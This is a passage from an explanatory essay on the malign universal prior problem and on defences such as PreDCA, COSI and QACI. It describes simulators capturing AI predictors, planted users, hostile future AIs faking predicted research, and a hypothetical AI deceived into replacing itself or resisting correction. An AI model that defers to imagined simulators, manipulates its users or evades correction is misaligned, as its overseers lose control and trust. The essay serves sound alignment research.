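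Christiano also had a statistical reason for expecting the captors to do well. Suppose each forecaster is scored on all the records that people feed into universal predictors before important decisions, using the logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. On average, no forecaster can outscore one whose probabilities exactly match the frequencies in those records. The captors would be trying to match them, so further data should on average increase their share of the weight until they deviate from those frequencies.

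Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors any given civilization, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. If so, the captors could concentrate their efforts by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which would save them 30 to 40 bits. In the table's example, even a 40-bit saving would leave the honest program 260 bits shorter.

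Another of Xu's estimates is much more favorable to the captors. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One programming language can express those rules in 6 bytes. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a reading rule gives about 16 bytes for a universe with intelligent life, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, Xu estimates that it takes at least a megabyte to specify the facts that distinguish our decision, such as that our universe has observers, that they discovered the universal prior, and that this decision is important. Captors who only care about such decisions would get much of that information without using extra bytes.

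The megabyte figure looks too high. If a program of a few hundred bits could compute our universe and find Ana's room, it would imply all of those facts, so together they couldn't contain more than a few hundred bits of information. Chance events in our history would make that program longer, but captors would also have to get those events right to reproduce a record shaped by them.

### How well could the captors guess?

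Critics soon asked how the captors could control a reading rule that they never see. In the Game of Life, the simplest rules start reading at the first moment, long before anything is alive. Xu replied that very large numbers can have short descriptions, so a rule that starts much later may be only slightly longer than one that starts immediately. Christiano suggested that the program could begin reading when a particular pattern appears, and the captors could produce that pattern when they were ready. The honest program needs a starting time too, since Ana started typing long after the universe began.

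In 2021 a critic raised a more thorough objection, imagining a Turing machine that computes a universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape, which has no effect on anything inside the universe. If the machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, with a 0 or a 1 under each reading head, it can be in 80 situations. In each one it might write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, all equally likely, so the captors lack the roughly 127 bits of information needed to identify the rule. Their universe looks the same under every rule, so no amount of intelligence or effort would let them do better, on average, than the odds the prior gives.

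Christiano accepted that the captors would have to guess the output rule but denied that this put them at a disadvantage, because the people who built a camera on Earth knew nothing about the rule either. If half of all rules swap 0s and 1s, that halves the weight of the honest program as well as the captured one. The captors can also ignore rules they can't influence. To influence the others, they could stage enormous particle collisions, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars or build a quadrillion cameras. In Christiano's made-up example, one rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads a particular camera on Earth and one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the most energetic events in the universe, which would give the captors a lead of 400 bits.

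Also, if the captors guess wrong about how a program reads their signals, they have no influence through that program, but they don't end up promoting the opposite of the answer they wanted. Suppose they send Ana's record as pulses of light, followed by their own answer, and the program reads every pulse the wrong way round. Its output contradicts her record from the first bit, so the predictor discards the program before it reaches the inverted answer.

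That reply shows how captors could steer a prediction that they can't observe, but it doesn't tell us how many bits a good guess costs. The critic eventually put numbers on each stage, and they pointed the other way:

| Stage | Critic's best guess |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 bits |
| The output has not started yet | 18 bits |
| The captors guess a usable output | 40 bits |
| They decide to copy records behind important decisions | 15 bits |
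| They decide to deviate | 5 bits |
| Total | 96 bits |

The critic compared this with a program that makes the anthropic update directly. That program would search for records that guide important decisions and predict them, and it would contain no agents who could betray the user. The critic guessed 30 bits for it, which would give it 2⁶⁶ times the weight of the captured program. But the guesses were very loose, ranging from 18 to 150 bits for finding a usable output and from 18 to 100 for the direct program.

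Christiano noted that 20 bits for the last two decisions meant that only one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He was less willing to accept the 30 bits, because he expected that for any program able to search for important decisions, there would be a simpler one that searched for signals the captors could send. Neither of them could measure these lengths, so both relied on intuitions about programs that nobody has written.

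### Making computation expensive

The universal prior doesn't penalize slow programs, but captors who simulate other universes to find Ana's record can't use that computing power for anything else. A critic in 2018 thought they might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves, especially since each civilization would be competing with rivals that had different values and so would have only a little influence.

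Christiano replied that this objection implies his conclusion. If few civilizations interfere, each one that does has a lot to gain. The gains become small only when so many interfere that they already control most of the predictions. Civilizations can also limit their losses by interfering with only a small probability. Interfering with a 1% chance lowers a civilization's weight by about seven bits, which a large lead can offset.

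Rivals might still cancel each other out. To avoid this, Xu suggests that 100 equally powerful civilizations could each give themselves a 1% chance of interfering, which would give each a hundredth of the available resources on average. They might also reach an acausal bargain and push together for a compromise. Both plans require civilizations to keep an agreement without ever meeting, and Xu warns that the reasoning gets very strange at this point.

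Historical detail is a more serious obstacle. Ana's answers may depend on a childhood illness or a conversation overheard on a bus, and recreating a particular history exactly could take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano conceded in 2018 that this difficulty might make the true universal prior safe once it had taken in real data. He didn't think it would protect an AI that only approximates the prior, because that AI would be no better than the captors at checking whether a simulated history was exactly right.

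A speed prior gives slow programs less weight. In the usual version, a program's weight is 2^(−L(p)) divided by the number of steps it takes, which is equivalent to adding the logarithm of its running time to its length. The captured program in the first table leads by 20 bits, so it would lose that lead if it took about a million times as many steps as the honest one. This penalty is mild compared with the hundreds of bits at stake elsewhere in the argument. The honest program is also slow, since it computes our universe from the beginning, so a speed prior would tend to favor a longer program that models only Ana and her room.

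*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a case very close to hers, in which a predictor has to say what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. It doubts that a speed prior would be enough, because a program could take aliens into account without simulating them. It could reason about them in general terms, as people do, and such reasoning can be both short and fast. A commenter asked how the program would then know what the aliens wanted it to output. That's a fair question, because general reasoning might suggest interference without revealing which answer the aliens had chosen.

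Xu adds a warning from alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can contain slow ones. The fastest way to solve a problem might be to search for a neural network that solves it and use the first one found. Searching for a fast network would take longer, so a penalty on total time could leave a network with computing power to spare for scheming.

Two other repairs target the anthropic update. In one, people would choose the programming language for their prior based on an unpredictable detail of their history. The captors would have to simulate that history to learn which language people chose, so no civilization could count on a large advantage. This works only if such simulations take a lot of computation and the captors can't coordinate across languages.

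The designers could also build the update into the honest predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign* warns that this would bring back the contest over copies, because aliens could build many similar predictors and feed them the same record, followed by bits that the aliens chose. Their simulations could even be real planets, which the essay calls zoos, with tiny robots that influence what the person in the room writes. Giving more weight to predictors with more influence over the universe might help, since each zoo would have less influence than a natural Earth. But the designers would then need a correct measure of influence before the predictor had learned anything, and aliens could exploit any mistake in it.

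### Simulators without the universal prior

No program can compute the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that captors therefore couldn't compute it or simulate anyone who did. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued in a review under Xu's post that the exact formula isn't important. She thinks the attack needs an AI that favors simple explanations and can reason well about which civilizations might exist and what they would simulate. It also needs hypotheses that directly concern the AI's own observations, a condition she calls cartesianism.

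She illustrates the idea with a story about a godlike being that wakes up in a chalk circle. Seven wizards have summoned it to save their world, and it wants to help whoever summoned it. The being soon understands the wizards' world, whose laws are simple and don't suggest a simulation. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. The existence of simulators would explain this, because they would have built the simulation around its point of view. It concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

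A commenter objected that no human reasons this way. The commenter argued that people are strongly attached to the individuals in front of them, and said no theory about distant civilizations would persuade them to stab a relative. An AI could have similar attachments and stop to ask for help whenever they conflicted with its more abstract reasoning. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. She thought that if it ignored small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would still influence it, because a cartesian AI would consider them astronomically more likely than the truth.

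### Asking for a page from 2050

With trained models, the agent that corrupts a prediction could be an AI in our own future. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a language model that only predicts text. They think of the process that collects its training data as a camera pointed at the world. They treat the prompt as words the camera has already recorded, and the model predicts what the camera would record next.

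Users could therefore show the model the top of a page dated 2050 from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If the model really predicted the rest, they could read decades of research in advance. The models of the time didn't seem to do this. In informal tests, text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. It could also label an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic again when it was dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They thought that training a model on documents in date order, or with dates attached, could probably get it to make real predictions.

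A model that does predict text from 2050 has to account for who will be writing then. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a brilliant page of alignment research from 2050 could come from an AI, which might be misaligned. If that AI knew that people in the past had asked models for pages from its time, it could publish a page designed to manipulate them.

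People could be harmed by reading the model's guess at what such an AI would write, even if no such AI ever exists. Even a rough guess might be dangerous, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence. The method is also least useful when people need it most. If misaligned AIs are unlikely in the future, the prediction is fairly safe, but people also have less to worry about.

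Asking for something unlikely makes the danger worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake whatever evidence the users ask about. Suppose it also assigns a one in a million chance that human researchers will completely solve alignment within a year. If the users ask it to predict a page that contains the solution, the hostile AI is about 100 times as likely as the researchers to have written that page, so the chance that it did is about 99%.

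Users could try to describe a future in which nobody has built a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using news reports that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilization back but spared enough safety researchers to continue the work. Such reports make new AIs less likely, but they can't rule out an AI that already exists, because it could have faked the reports. The probability that such an AI already exists therefore limits how unlikely a request can be and still be safe.

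Shorter predictions leave less time for a dangerous AI to appear. Users could divide a research problem into parts and ask for many short predictions side by side, but each one would still carry a risk. If every prediction had an independent 1% chance of coming from a hostile AI, they should expect about one such prediction in every 100. They also couldn't safely join the predictions end to end, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight already looks like the work of an AI, and each further year would look more suspicious. The same problem would affect any attempt to predict a very long deliberation like Ana's one stage at a time.

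Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach a model to predict only what humans write. But a hostile AI could still get the text it wanted past this filter by persuading humans to write it.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider Bostrom's anthropic capture. If the model treats a simulation as a likely source of its training data, clever prompts won't help, because any situation that a prompt describes could also occur in a simulation.

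The outcome depends on how the model represents its camera. If it has a fixed representation of the camera as a physical process that collects text on Earth, simulations elsewhere are irrelevant because they have different cameras. If it searches through every process that could have produced its data, as Solomonoff's method does, the simulations become relevant again. Training might favor the fixed representation, since modeling simulators doesn't improve a model's score. But a model that learned a very general way of searching for explanations would still include simulators among its hypotheses. The two kinds of model could give identical answers on all ordinary text, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that people would have to look inside a model to be confident which kind they had.

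## Kosoy's attempt to filter out simulators when identifying the user, from 2022

In 2022 Kosoy outlined PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a way for an AI to rule out simulators before it decides whom to serve. The AI works out what its user already wants, in the form of a utility function (a rule that scores every possible world), rather than what the user would conclude after a long deliberation. But it still has to identify the user, and a planted user would capture it just as a planted Ana would capture an AI that follows her verdict. Kosoy's defence against that attack could therefore protect a deliberation too, and QACI, a proposal that relies on one, borrowed from it.

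### Which programs does a universe run?

The defence rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). The theory tries to remove cartesianism, in which an AI's hypotheses are directly about its own observations, and which Kosoy blames for the attack. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she gave the podcaster Daniel Filan the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. A cartesian AI might then take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever its pixels are all black. "All my pixels are black" is a very short description from the AI's point of view, so including it makes the hypothesis only a few bits longer. A physicist would immediately dismiss the hypothesis, because the laws of physics give that camera no special role.

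A physicalist AI describes the universe from the outside and then looks for itself inside it, so it needs a test for which programs a universe runs. Suppose a shop till adds up a bill and prints £11 on the receipt. If the adding program had output £12, the receipt would look different, so the universe runs that program. If a program that nobody ever runs had a different output, nothing physical would change. Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical version of this test the bridge transform. An AI that knows its own source code can apply the test to itself. A hypothesis predicts that the AI will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, changing its program's output for a red-room input would change the physical world.

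The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because it represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one used in ordinary probability theory. The AI chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Using a set lets the AI suppose that a program has one output or another without first assigning odds to them. With a single distribution, the test for whether a program is running would count nearly every program as running all the time.

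Under Kosoy's theory, an attacker gains no advantage by making many copies. A million planted rooms would count for no more than one, because a universe either runs the AI's program on a given input or it doesn't. Kosoy doesn't think the number of copies is a well-defined quantity. She asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors, contains two AIs. If two servers in different rooms count as two, it's hard to say at what point two become one.

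Physicalism also removes most of the captors' advantage in description length. In the invented table of lengths from the universal prior argument, 350 of the honest program's 450 bits specified where to read Ana's answers and how to turn them into bits. A physicalist AI can locate itself without these instructions, so the honest hypothesis needs only the 100 bits for its laws and starting state. The captured hypothesis also drops its instructions, but it still needs 80 bits for its laws and 30 for the inhabitants' decision to interfere, which makes the honest hypothesis at least 10 bits shorter. But if the captors' universe had 60-bit laws, the captured hypothesis could be 10 bits shorter instead, so the AI still needs some way to deal with simulators.

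### Who could have stopped the AI?

Without a filter, an AI that serves its makers will serve simulators if it believes they made it, and they only have to fool it briefly. Kosoy described to Filan a simulation in which something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a program the simulators chose, and something horrible happens if it refuses. An AI on Earth that believes it is in this simulation obeys. Nothing wonderful happens, which shows that the AI was wrong, but by then the program has already replaced it. Some false threats would never be discovered, because an AI that always obeys never sees what happens when it refuses.

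PreDCA's defence begins by listing the AI's precursors in each hypothesis. An agent is a precursor if it could have acted in a way that kept the universe from ever running the AI's program. If Ana leads the project and could have cancelled it, she is a precursor, and so is the director who hired her. In a simulation hypothesis, the simulator is one too, since it could have chosen not to run the simulation. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does isn't a precursor, so the AI can't create somebody who is easy to please and then serve that person. Changing Ana's mind wouldn't help the AI either, because only Ana as she was before the change counts.

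The definition can miss the most obvious precursors. If a hypothesis makes it certain that Ana builds the AI, supposing that she cancels the project contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggested also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ana's decision open.

Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI on Earth and its distant copies share one universe, raises another difficulty. The program would run on Earth even if the distant superintelligence did nothing, so the superintelligence isn't a precursor, as intended. But if the superintelligence would run the program whatever happened on Earth, Ana isn't a precursor either, because the program would still run somewhere if she cancelled her project. This is less of a problem if the superintelligence only knows about the AI because it simulates Earth. The simulation then includes Ana's own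 program, so when we suppose that Ana cancels, she cancels there too.

Once the AI has its list of precursors, it sorts them into benign, malign and irrelevant. Humans are benign. Animals and earlier AIs that belong to the AI's ordinary history are irrelevant. To find malign precursors, the AI would assess each agent's intelligence and computing power, and compare the agent with a rough model of the human brain.

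To measure an agent's intelligence, the AI would first look for a simple utility function that explains what the agent does. In his plain-language summary of PreDCA, Martín Soto gives the example of a shopper who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. "Pick red things" is a shorter explanation than a list of the four items, so the AI would prefer it. The AI would then estimate how many other ways of behaving would score higher by that function, and would rate the agent as more intelligent the fewer there are.

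In the last stage, assistance, the AI discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor, however well the hypothesis fits the evidence. It then combines the utility functions of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses and acts on the result. In the valley example, the AI preferred computers to forest because it was 90% confident that its Ana was planted. If a perfect filter removes the planted Anas, the AI puts all its confidence in the hypotheses that previously held only 10%, and the forest is ahead again by 8 to 2.

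An imperfect filter might not save the forest. Suppose the captors still have a 10-bit lead, which gives them about a thousand times the weight of the honest hypothesis. To keep the chance of a planted Ana below 37.5%, the filter can let through no more than about one part in 1,700 of their weight. Kosoy told Filan that simulators might have a hundred-bit advantage if the AI is cartesian, and no realistic classifier could make up for that. Physicalism therefore has to shrink the lead before the filter can work.

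The classifier was one of Kosoy's main worries, and she admitted that she had no concrete plan for building it because it needs knowledge from outside computer science. She also worried that the definition of a precursor might have serious conceptual holes. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as their inferred utility function requires, so if it has chosen the wrong people, it might not let anyone correct it.

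### Soto's simulators

In a critique following his summary, Soto doubted that a model of human thinking would be precise enough to catch the attackers, since they could make themselves look as human as they needed to. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary because she had found another way to identify the user.

Suppose Ana sits at a terminal in the same room as the AI. She sees every symbol it prints, and it watches her through a camera. If the AI had printed something else, Ana would have seen the difference almost immediately, and her reaction would soon have reached the camera. No other agent has such a short, tight loop with the AI early in its life. Kosoy would set a threshold for how tight the loop has to be, and count any agent that meets it as a candidate user. The AI would discard a hypothesis with no candidate or with more than one. (Ana's sealed room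 would fail this test as it stands. The AI only gets a transcript, and nothing it does reaches her.)

Soto suggested that a simulator could get into the loop between the AI and Ana. It could make tiny changes to the simulation that depended on its own behavior from moment to moment, and it could slow the simulation down to read the AI's output before the simulated Ana did. But under Kosoy's rule this would backfire, because the AI would find two candidates for the user and discard the hypothesis.

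Soto then asked whether the simulator could remove Ana from the loop and take her place. Kosoy said it couldn't, because a simulation that fails to match what the AI sees is refuted, so the simulation has to compute the AI responding to Ana responding to the AI. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't know every detail of Ana's brain, which leaves room to delay her reactions slightly. Kosoy answered that a slightly slower Ana would still be within the threshold.

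Kosoy's argument is the stronger one in this exchange as long as the threshold allows some margin, but she also raised a more serious problem. The simulation might contain only a crude Ana, good enough to fool a camera but too simple to count as an agent, and the simulator could then be the only candidate for the user. Kosoy thought the AI might have to accept crude agents as possible users, or that anything able to pass for Ana might be an agent with similar goals. She said settling this would probably take more mathematics.

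A fully detailed planted Ana is even harder to exclude. Her makers don't need to enter the loop, because she is already in it and holds the opinions they chose. The original PreDCA could still identify her makers as malign precursors. But if the AI drops the classifier, the hypothesis has only one candidate user and passes.

Soto objected more broadly that the space of hypotheses is too large, and contains too many possible attacks, for any human-designed procedure to remove them all. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where some protocols are immune to every attack in a vast space if certain mathematical conjectures hold. Soto conceded the point. The comparison shows that a large number of attacks doesn't make defence impossible, but a cryptographer starts with an exact definition of what an attacker can do, and Kosoy was still revising her definition of a user.

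Soto and Kosoy also argued about whether the test for running programs could detect people who don't exist. Suppose a computer only searches a mathematical theory for contradictions. A second program simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a contradiction turns up, and outputs whether the person screamed. The search result determines the second program's output, so the test might count both programs as running and detect a person in pain. Kosoy replied that a real simulation of a person would involve many other computations, such as everything else the person did in the room. A bare search leaves no physical trace of these, so the test finds no person. Soto accepted this answer, which is convincing because an agent is much more than a single bit of output.

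A more practical dispute was about how the AI revises its hypotheses. An AI with limited computing power can't check them all, so it will use shortcuts, and Soto worried that something with goals of its own could develop inside those shortcuts. Kosoy said that the AI would use an algorithm that provably finds the right hypothesis with high probability, or at least one that mathematicians have good reason to think does. A reader of Soto's summary complained that this amounts to assuming a future theory will solve the problem. That complaint seems fair, because Kosoy has a research plan for finding the algorithm, but the protocol can't work without it.

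### What the milkmaid believes

In Kosoy's story of the chalk circle, a godlike being decides that simulators are its true summoners. A commenter asked whether Kosoy would come to believe in such simulators herself if she thought about them long enough. If she wouldn't, a clever AI might not either.

Kosoy answered that the attack depends on the point of view of the agent reasoning about it. The being has a special place in its world, so somebody might want to simulate it. A milkmaid in the same world can know the same facts and still doubt the idea, because hardly anyone would gain by attacking her. If she did believe in simulators, they would probably be different ones, who had some reason to care about milkmaids. A powerful cartesian AI is in the being's position and its user is closer to the milkmaid's, so the user can't check the AI's reasoning by asking whether it sounds convincing.

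Kosoy calls theorizing about other universes and the simulators who might live in them "metacosmology". The commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument. Kosoy thought this was only because nobody knows much metacosmology yet. She argued that high confidence would be reasonable if the hypothesis that we live in a simulation could explain the exact values of physical constants and nothing else could. Her example shows that good reasoning could convince an AI, but it gives no reason to expect that metacosmology will ever have such a success.

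The commenter also wondered why a clever AI couldn't invent physicalism itself. Kosoy thought it might, but that this could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The physicalist reasoner would be another hypothesis inside a cartesian AI, with its own goals that might differ from the user's.

Kosoy hopes to prove that the difference in viewpoint disappears for an AI that is physicalist from the start. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose simulators want to copy the experiences of Alice, a powerful agent, but not those of Bob. Alice can see Bob, so they have to simulate him too. As a physicalist, Bob expects to find himself wherever a universe runs his program, including in a simulation made to copy Alice's experiences.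 He should therefore give the possibility of being in that simulation as much weight as Alice does.

If the conjecture holds for an AI and Ana, the AI won't believe in a simulation unless Ana has equally good reason to. Any simulation it does believe in will contain Ana, in the same tight loop, so the AI will still work for her. This would be a much better defence than a classifier, because nobody would need to recognize an attacker.

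The conjecture requires each agent to see nearly everything the other sees, and an AI that knows Ana only through 10,000 typed answers sees far less than that. The simulators could give it a version of Ana who differs from the real one in ways the answers don't reveal. Ana would also have to reason like a physicalist, and Kosoy says it's unclear whether humans do. In 2022 Kosoy suspected that the agents might also need similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to get its utility function from Ana.

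A blunter remedy would be an atheist prior, which excludes simulators from the AI's hypotheses. Nelson had listed a fixed assumption of this kind as one way his own plan could fail. One reader of Soto's summary thought that every safety proposal has to assume we aren't in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, because no plan could succeed against one. Soto replied that the danger depends on whether the AI concludes it is in such a simulation, not on whether we are in one.

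Soto would have welcomed an AI that always rejected simulation hypotheses, but he saw no easy way to build one. The AI might describe physics in terms that nobody anticipated, and its designers would need a rule that still recognized a simulation. The rule could also exclude too much. If distant superintelligences really do run copies of AIs, a rule that removed every universe containing such simulations would remove the true one. PreDCA's filter is more selective, since it removes a universe only if a malign agent there could have prevented the AI from existing.

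### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

By 2023 Kosoy had simplified the protocol and renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator is given a full description of how another agent behaves, including how it would act in situations that never arise, and pursues that agent's goals far more effectively than the agent does. In each hypothesis, the AI finds all the agents and picks out the user. If there is no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function from the time before the AI began to influence them. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected score across the remaining hypotheses, where the score in each hypothesis comes from the utility function of the user found there.

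This outline drops the stage that labelled agents as malign, so it relies more on the agreement conjecture. The rule about multiple users could also cause problems in Yudkowsky's scenario. If a distant superintelligence really does run the AI's program with a planted user beside it, the true hypothesis might contain two users, and the AI would then discard it and keep only false ones.

In an optional further step, the AI would work out the beliefs of each hypothesis's user and find a negotiated compromise between all the possible users. Kosoy included this step because the simpler version doesn't allow for acausal trade. It would be risky if any planted users had survived the earlier steps, since they would influence the compromise.

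Physicalism itself had a limitation, which Kosoy called the monotonicity principle. The AI could assign positive or zero value to the running of a program, but never negative value. If Ana thought it terrible for a universe to run a simulation of someone in agony, the AI could not represent her view. Kosoy considered this by far the biggest problem with the theory. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the restriction. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation, or COSI.

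In 2023 Kosoy still described the protocol as an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not yet rigorous. She planned to turn it into a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, prove things about that model, and gradually make the assumptions more realistic. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, wrote in a review under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the protocol matters mainly as a proof of concept. He guessed that some version of it could be provably aligned, given enough time, but expected better ideas to come along. Kosoy's more recent publications cover the underlying learning theory, such as how to score a learner that may give several answers at once, and don't develop the method for identifying users.

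A later critic worried that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. The critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she hopes people will build one based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have extensively checked its assumptions.

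## Marking the real deliberation with unique data in the QACI proposal, 2022 and 2023

PreDCA finds the user by searching for an agent that has the right relation to the AI, so it needs an exact definition of an agent. Tamsin Leake kept Kosoy's idea of an AI that surveys the universe from outside, but wanted it to search for something easier to define. The designers would create a blob, a random string of bits so long that the same string is very unlikely to appear elsewhere. The AI could find the right computer, and the person using it, by finding the blob.

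Leake named the plan QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. It first appeared in 2022, and Leake and Persson published a mathematical version in 2023. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a European non-profit of that name and called QACI its foremost agenda "for the moment".

### A week that begins with noise

Suppose Ana now has an ordinary office and a laptop. On Monday a program fills a file on the laptop with random bits, which form the question blob. She opens the file, sees gibberish, and about a week later saves an answer. The designers then launch an AI whose goal depends on what Ana would have answered if the file had contained a different string of the same length.

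The first replacement string is a request in plain English, such as "please return a good scoring function over actions", padded with zeros to the full length. A scoring function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every action the AI could take. If Ana can write a good one in a week, the deliberation ends there. Otherwise she writes notes, and her answer asks for another week in which the file contains those notes. The second Ana starts from the same Monday morning with no memory of the first Ana's week, but she can read the notes and add to them. The chain continues until one of them returns a scoring function.

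A deliberation of 1,000 years would take about 52,000 of these weeks, and no Ana in it would age more than a week. Everything she learns has to fit into the file, which Leake later described as holding a gigabyte.

Ana's answers are mathematical expressions, so she can do more than leave notes. She can ask for the result of a calculation that no real computer could finish, and the next Ana will find it in her file. She can also ask for several weeks to be run in parallel, and then one more to compare the results. Leake uses this to protect against accidents, such as a truck hitting Ana on the way to work. If each week had a 1% chance of ending badly, the chance of three independent weeks all ending badly would be one in a million.

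The AI doesn't write the questions, so it can't phrase one to produce an easy goal. It can't change Ana either, because her week is over before anyone launches the AI. PreDCA also relies on the user as she was before the AI could affect her, and Leake credits Kosoy with the idea.

Ana can tell when she is in a hypothetical week because her file contains English instead of the noise that was in the real one. Leake considers whether this discovery might drive a person mad, but thinks somebody who understood the idea beforehand could accept it and get on with the work.

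The plan also needs an AI that does its best to solve a mathematical problem and affects the world only through the single action it outputs. That action might be a computer command that builds and starts a better AI. Leake treats building the first AI as a separate problem and asks only whether its goal would point to the right person.

### Taking out one blob and putting in another

To find out what Ana would have answered, the AI has to replace the blob and leave the rest of the world alone. Picture a printed page with the word "lamp" in the middle. One program cuts out the word and returns two things, the word and the page with a gap in it. A second program takes the page with the gap and any other four-letter word, and returns a complete page. QACI does this with the state of an entire universe. If ω is a world-state, b is the blob and τ is everything else, then

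f(ω) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = ω′

where ω′ is the same world with the string b′ where b used to be. The two programs have to work for every b′ of the right length, so applying f to ω′ must return b′ and the same τ. This rules out a program that carries its own copy of the blob and prints it whatever the world contains.

Many pairs of programs will pass this test, and Leake and Persson give each pair a weight. In simplified notation, it is

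weight = K(f, g) × T(ω) × average over b′ of [ S(ω, ω′) / R ]

The four quantities are:

- K, the simplicity of the two programs taken together. Shorter programs get more weight.
- T, the weight of the world-state in time. A state that takes ten times as many steps of computation to reach gets about a hundredth of the weight. A state in an unlikely quantum branch also gets less.
- S, the extent to which the original world and the altered one share a past. Without it, g could put the new question into a world where somebody else owns the laptop.
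- R, the number of steps that the two programs take to run.

The AI looks for the question blob in the future of an earlier blob, and T is measured in steps from there. It then replaces the question, looks for answers in the future of the altered world and reads each answer as a scoring function. Finally, it takes a weighted average of the scoring functions over every universe and location it has considered.

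No computer could carry out this search, so the AI has to guess the result. Leake thinks this is more feasible than it sounds, because people can say whether a friend is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle, even though an exact answer would require computing the history of the universe up to that friend.

The programs f and g must specify where to read Ana's answers and how to turn them into bits, a requirement that Kosoy's physicalism had removed. An attacker who can write somewhere more conspicuous than a laptop therefore regains an advantage, unless the blob or the rules for locating it cancel that advantage.

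### What 100 random bits can protect against

In QACI, the signature that Leake and Persson attach to each answer is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes, and the question blob is even longer. The calculations below, which are not Leake and Persson's but follow from their formula, use a 100-bit blob to simplify the arithmetic.

| How another copy of the blob could arise | Result for a 100-bit blob | Effect of making the blob longer |
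|---|---|---|
| By accident | 1 chance in 1.27 × 10³⁰ at any given place | Each extra bit halves the chance |
| Somebody who has seen it copies it | Certain | Almost none |
| Somebody tries every string, each in its own quantum branch | Certain in one branch, which has 1/(1.27 × 10³⁰) of the weight | None, if Ana's bits also came from quantum noise |

An accidental match is unlikely at any one place, but the AI considers a great many places. About 2¹⁰⁰ places have addresses of 100 bits, so if they all contain random noise, there's a good chance that one of them matches Ana's blob. If her laptop takes 320 bits to locate, as her keyboard did in the universal prior example, the accidental match has a much shorter address than the real one, so K gives it far more weight. So a blob has to be a good deal longer than the description of its own location. QACI's blobs are over two billion bits long,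 which is easily enough.

The file's length does not prevent copying. An AI on Earth could duplicate a file of that size in seconds, and so could someone in a distant universe who simulated Earth in enough detail to read the laptop's memory. A random file is no harder to copy than Ana's typed answers, which Christiano's captors could copy.

An alien superintelligence might not need to see the blob. QACI's sketch of physics uses the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. The alien could measure 100 quantum coin tosses, write down the results and build a planted Ana next to them. In one branch out of 2¹⁰⁰, the results would exactly match the real Ana's file. The alien would never know which branch that was, but it could follow the same plan in all of them.

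Leake lists this as an open problem and asks for help from somebody who knows more physics. The formula penalizes the alien because the successful branch has only a tiny share of the alien's weight. But if Ana's bits came from quantum noise, the branch in which her file contains this exact string has an equally small share of the weight of her Monday morning. The two penalties then cancel, and adding bits to the blob doesn't help, since each one halves both shares.

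Ana could instead use an ordinary program to expand a short random seed into a long file. Her branch would then lose weight only for the seed, but an alien that knew the program would also need to guess only the seed. In both cases, the result depends on how simple the alien's universe is and how easy its forgery is to locate.

### Answers forged after the week is over

Once the AI has found the right laptop and replaced the question, it must find Ana's answer somewhere in the future of that altered world. Somebody in that future will probably launch another AI, which could fill everything it controls with files that look like Ana's answers but serve its own goals. An early version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, searched all of time for people answering questions, so it could have mistaken such forgeries for real answers. It suggested strongly favoring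 people who came before the AI.

The later formula has a rule that is supposed to do this. For each pair of programs, it counts only the matching world-states with the highest T, which are usually the earliest. Leake hoped that answers found shortly after the question would mostly come from Ana, because she finishes within a week.

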